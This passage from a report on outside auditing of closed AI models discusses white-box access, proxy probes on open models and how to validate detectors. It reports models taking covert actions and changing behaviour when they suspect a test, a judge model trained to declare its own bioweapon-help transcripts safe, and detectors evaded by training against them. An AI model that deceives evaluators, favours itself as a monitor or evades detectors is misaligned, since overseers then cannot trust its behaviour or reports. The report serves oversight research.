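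No alarm threshold helps detect a state that leaves no trace in the text, because an alarm is then equally likely whether or not the state is present, and both likelihood ratios are 1. An auditor can also check an alarm by reading the transcript, but a missing alarm gives the auditor nothing specific to check.

An auditor who wants to claim that problems are rare should read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. If none of 299 sampled transcripts contains a false report, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all unflagged transcripts contain one. This bound comes from reading the sample, so it holds even if the proxy is useless.

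### The case for direct access

*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to the target's internals. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wrote it with AVERI, a nonprofit institute. According to Fortune (2026), AVERI's aim is outside auditing of leading AI models, and its founder, Miles Brundage, is a former policy researcher at OpenAI.

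The argument is that a model may behave well only because it suspects a test, and that black-box methods can't rule this out. Apollo Research supports it with an experiment on OpenAI's o3. The model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed the passages of reasoning in which it considered that it was being evaluated, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. This required editing o3's raw reasoning, which ordinary API customers can't do. Apollo concludes that evaluators should assume that awareness of being tested affects every black-box result. An experiment on one model can't justify a conclusion that broad, although Anthropic also found unspoken awareness of being tested inside its own models.

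Apollo and AVERI ask for several kinds of access:

| Access to the target | What an evaluator could do with it | What a proxy offers in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | Find stated suspicions of a test, and signs that a deception was deliberate | Nothing, since the proxy's own reasoning is about the proxy's choices |
| Activations | Look for suspicions or goals that the model doesn't state | A reading of whatever the visible text reveals |
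| A steerable version | Suppress the internal signal for "this is a test" and see whether behaviour changes | The same experiment on a different model |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model on correct answers to reveal abilities it was hiding | Nothing |
| A version with fewer safety restrictions | Look for tendencies that safety training suppressed but didn't remove | Nothing |

They also propose parity between inside and outside evaluators. If a company's own evaluators used a certain kind of access, its outside evaluators should get something equivalent, unless the company can show that the outside evaluators don't need it or can do equally rigorous work another way. For example, Anthropic suppressed representations of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Under parity, an outside evaluator could repeat that test.

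European rules come closer to this than the White House accord. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models accompanies the AI Act, which obliges providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them. According to Apollo's description in May 2026, the code requires state-of-the-art evaluations for risks including loss of control of a model, and methods that minimise the chance of a model deceiving its evaluators. Adequate access for a provider's in-house evaluators includes the chain of thought and, as appropriate, activations, gradients and logits. Apollo and AVERI want official guidelines on what counts as state-of-the-art access, which suggests that the code alone hasn't secured such access for outsiders.

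Apollo does evaluations for AI companies, so it would benefit from the access it recommends. Access alone would not be enough, because deception probes have often failed on new kinds of lies even when applied to the lying model's own activations. Apollo also expects activations to be harder to suppress through training than outputs. The FAR.AI team agree for ordinary reinforcement learning, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu stopped a detector from firing by training directly against it through the activations.

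### Intellectual property and security

Providers have reasons to refuse this access. Competitors could use raw reasoning to train their own models, and activations reveal far more than text about how a model works. A version with fewer safety restrictions may answer dangerous questions that the public version refuses, so a leak could also harm people outside the company.

Apollo Research thinks access is compatible with these concerns if companies and governments build the infrastructure now. It suggests running the most sensitive evaluations in protected, isolated environments, but leaves the technical details to researchers. The evaluator's software could, for instance, run on hardware the provider controls and output only agreed results. The weights and activations would then stay with the provider.

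However, the provider could influence what the evaluator sees and publishes. In Desai's example, an evaluator accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for a broader endorsement. An isolated environment makes this easier, and harder for readers to notice, unless the report states which tests the provider allowed.

### What proxies offer in the meantime

An outsider with ordinary access to the target's outputs can use a proxy today without further permission. The provider can't limit what the auditor does with the proxy. The auditor also doesn't have to tell the provider which detector it is using, so the provider has less opportunity to train a model to evade that detector.

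Critics can also recompute every proxy score if the auditor publishes the transcripts, the name of the open model and the probe's weights. This is harder with a closed model, which may change without notice.

Most of these advantages also apply to a text-reading judge built on an open model, which costs about the same to run. But a judge could favour the model it is checking. The FAR.AI team trained a model that gave accurate safety verdicts on nearly everything, but always declared transcripts of itself helping with bioweapons safe. It recognised its own transcripts without a label. A linear probe avoids this risk because, as the team point out, it has no goals for another model to appeal to. An auditor can also reduce the risk by choosing a judge from a different developer.

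Proxies are available and repeatable, which makes them useful for screening but not necessarily accurate. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit as resting on "deep, secure access to non-public information". By that definition, a study based on public outputs and an open model would not be a frontier AI audit, whatever its results.

### Deploying an open model instead

A company that needs to monitor a model's internals could use an open-weight model instead of a closed one. For example, a bank that wants to run a probe on its email agent could build the agent on an open-weight model and read its actual activations, without needing a surrogate or the provider's consent.

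Using an open model means giving up some capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding how long ago a public closed model first matched an open model's score on a combined benchmark index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Epoch AI, using a different index, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

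For many users, a delay of three to six months matters little. A bank that was satisfied with the best closed model in the summer could now get about the same benchmark performance from an open one. But the gap may be larger on a particular task than on an index, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The user also has to run a very large model, and to build and test a probe for it, because activations are only useful with a working detector.

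Switching to an open model doesn't help an auditor assigned to assess Claude or Gemini. But the small gap between open and closed models makes replay more promising, because many published tests used proxies far weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro. A stronger proxy still receives only the transcript, but it should follow a long agent transcript better and less often mistake a true but obscure statement for an invention.

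### Letting the provider run the auditor's probe

A compromise is for the auditor to develop a probe on open models and for the provider to run it on the target. Bakker and Louizos suggest a similar use for their method, in which someone applies a probe to a private model and private data without sharing either. With their anchors, the procedure would be:

1. The auditor trains a probe on open models and gives the provider its weights, the anchor texts and exact instructions for recording activations.
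2. The provider runs the anchor texts through the target once and stores the activations.
3. For each case under audit, the provider records the target's activations, measures their angles to the stored ones and applies the probe.
4. The provider returns one score per case.

The auditor never receives any activations, which removes much of the intellectual property objection. Bakker and Louizos note that developers already run activation probes in public models to limit misuse, so the request isn't technically unusual.

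The transfer can fail, as it did for mathematics on GPT-OSS, without anyone noticing. The auditor should therefore include cases with known answers, such as reports already confirmed or refuted using a log. If the probe can't separate the true cases from the false ones, its other scores aren't evidence. The auditor can also measure how far each case is from its nearest anchor. Bakker and Louizos found that real conversations were further from anchors drawn from a curated dataset, and suggest that such poor coverage is related to poor transfer.

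The auditor also has to trust the provider to run the probe on the model that customers use and to return every score. Once the provider has the probe, it could train later models to evade it. An agreement could require the provider to commit to a model version before receiving the probe, and an inspector inside the isolated environment could confirm that it did.

### Testing a proxy before relying on it

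To find out how much is lost by using a proxy, researchers can treat an open model as if it were closed. They hide its activations from the people who build the proxy's detector, then use those activations to check the result. Kimi K3.1 Pro could stand in for the closed model, with Amazon Ergo as the proxy. By Raschka's measure, Ergo is 84 days behind Kimi, about as far as Kimi is behind the closed frontier.

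A full test would have these steps:

1. Have the stand-in target do tasks with logs or hidden tests, so that the labels don't depend on a judge. Remove anything a closed provider would withhold, including raw reasoning.
2. Keep the stand-in's whole model family, and the test tasks, out of the detector's training data.
3. Fix the proxy, the layer, the pooling method and the rule for setting the threshold before anyone sees the stand-in's labels.
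4. Train a reference probe on the stand-in's own activations, using separate tasks.
5. Give a strong text-reading judge the same visible transcripts, and let its developers tune the prompt on the detector's training data.
6. Set every detector's threshold on separate innocent runs, then report the share of bad runs each one catches at the same false-positive rate per run.
7. Repeat with stand-ins from other families, and report the worst result as well as the average.

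The study by Bakker and Louizos is a good example of several of these steps. It includes a reference probe on each target and fixed the choice of transferred probe before introducing new model families and their labels. But its main comparisons don't include a text-reading judge, so it can't show whether an auditor needs activations.

Suppose a test of replay on 100 misreports had these invented results at a 1% false-positive rate:

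| Detector | Misreports caught |
|---|---|
| Probe on the stand-in's own activations | 80 |
| Text-reading judge | 55 |
| Proxy replay | 50 |
| Judge and replay combined | 62 |

The 30-misreport gap between the reference probe and replay would estimate what outsiders lose without access. Replay would be slightly worse than the judge, so an auditor who could use only one should choose the judge. The combination catches seven more misreports than the judge alone, but the evidence for that gain is weak. If the combination caught 12 misreports that the judge missed and missed 5 that the judge caught, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in seven. A convincing test would need several hundred misreports.

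An auditor who wants to claim that a model knew its report was false needs a harder version of the test that includes sincere mistakes among the innocent runs. Researchers can create some of these mistakes by giving the stand-in a corrupted tool result that it has no reason to doubt.

Good results on open stand-ins would justify trying the detector on a closed model, where the auditor should repeat the last measurements on cases that can be labeled from a log. The auditor can often do this for misreporting and reward hacking without the provider's help. Knowledge and hidden aims can't be labeled from logs, and the remaining checks require access to the closed model's internals.
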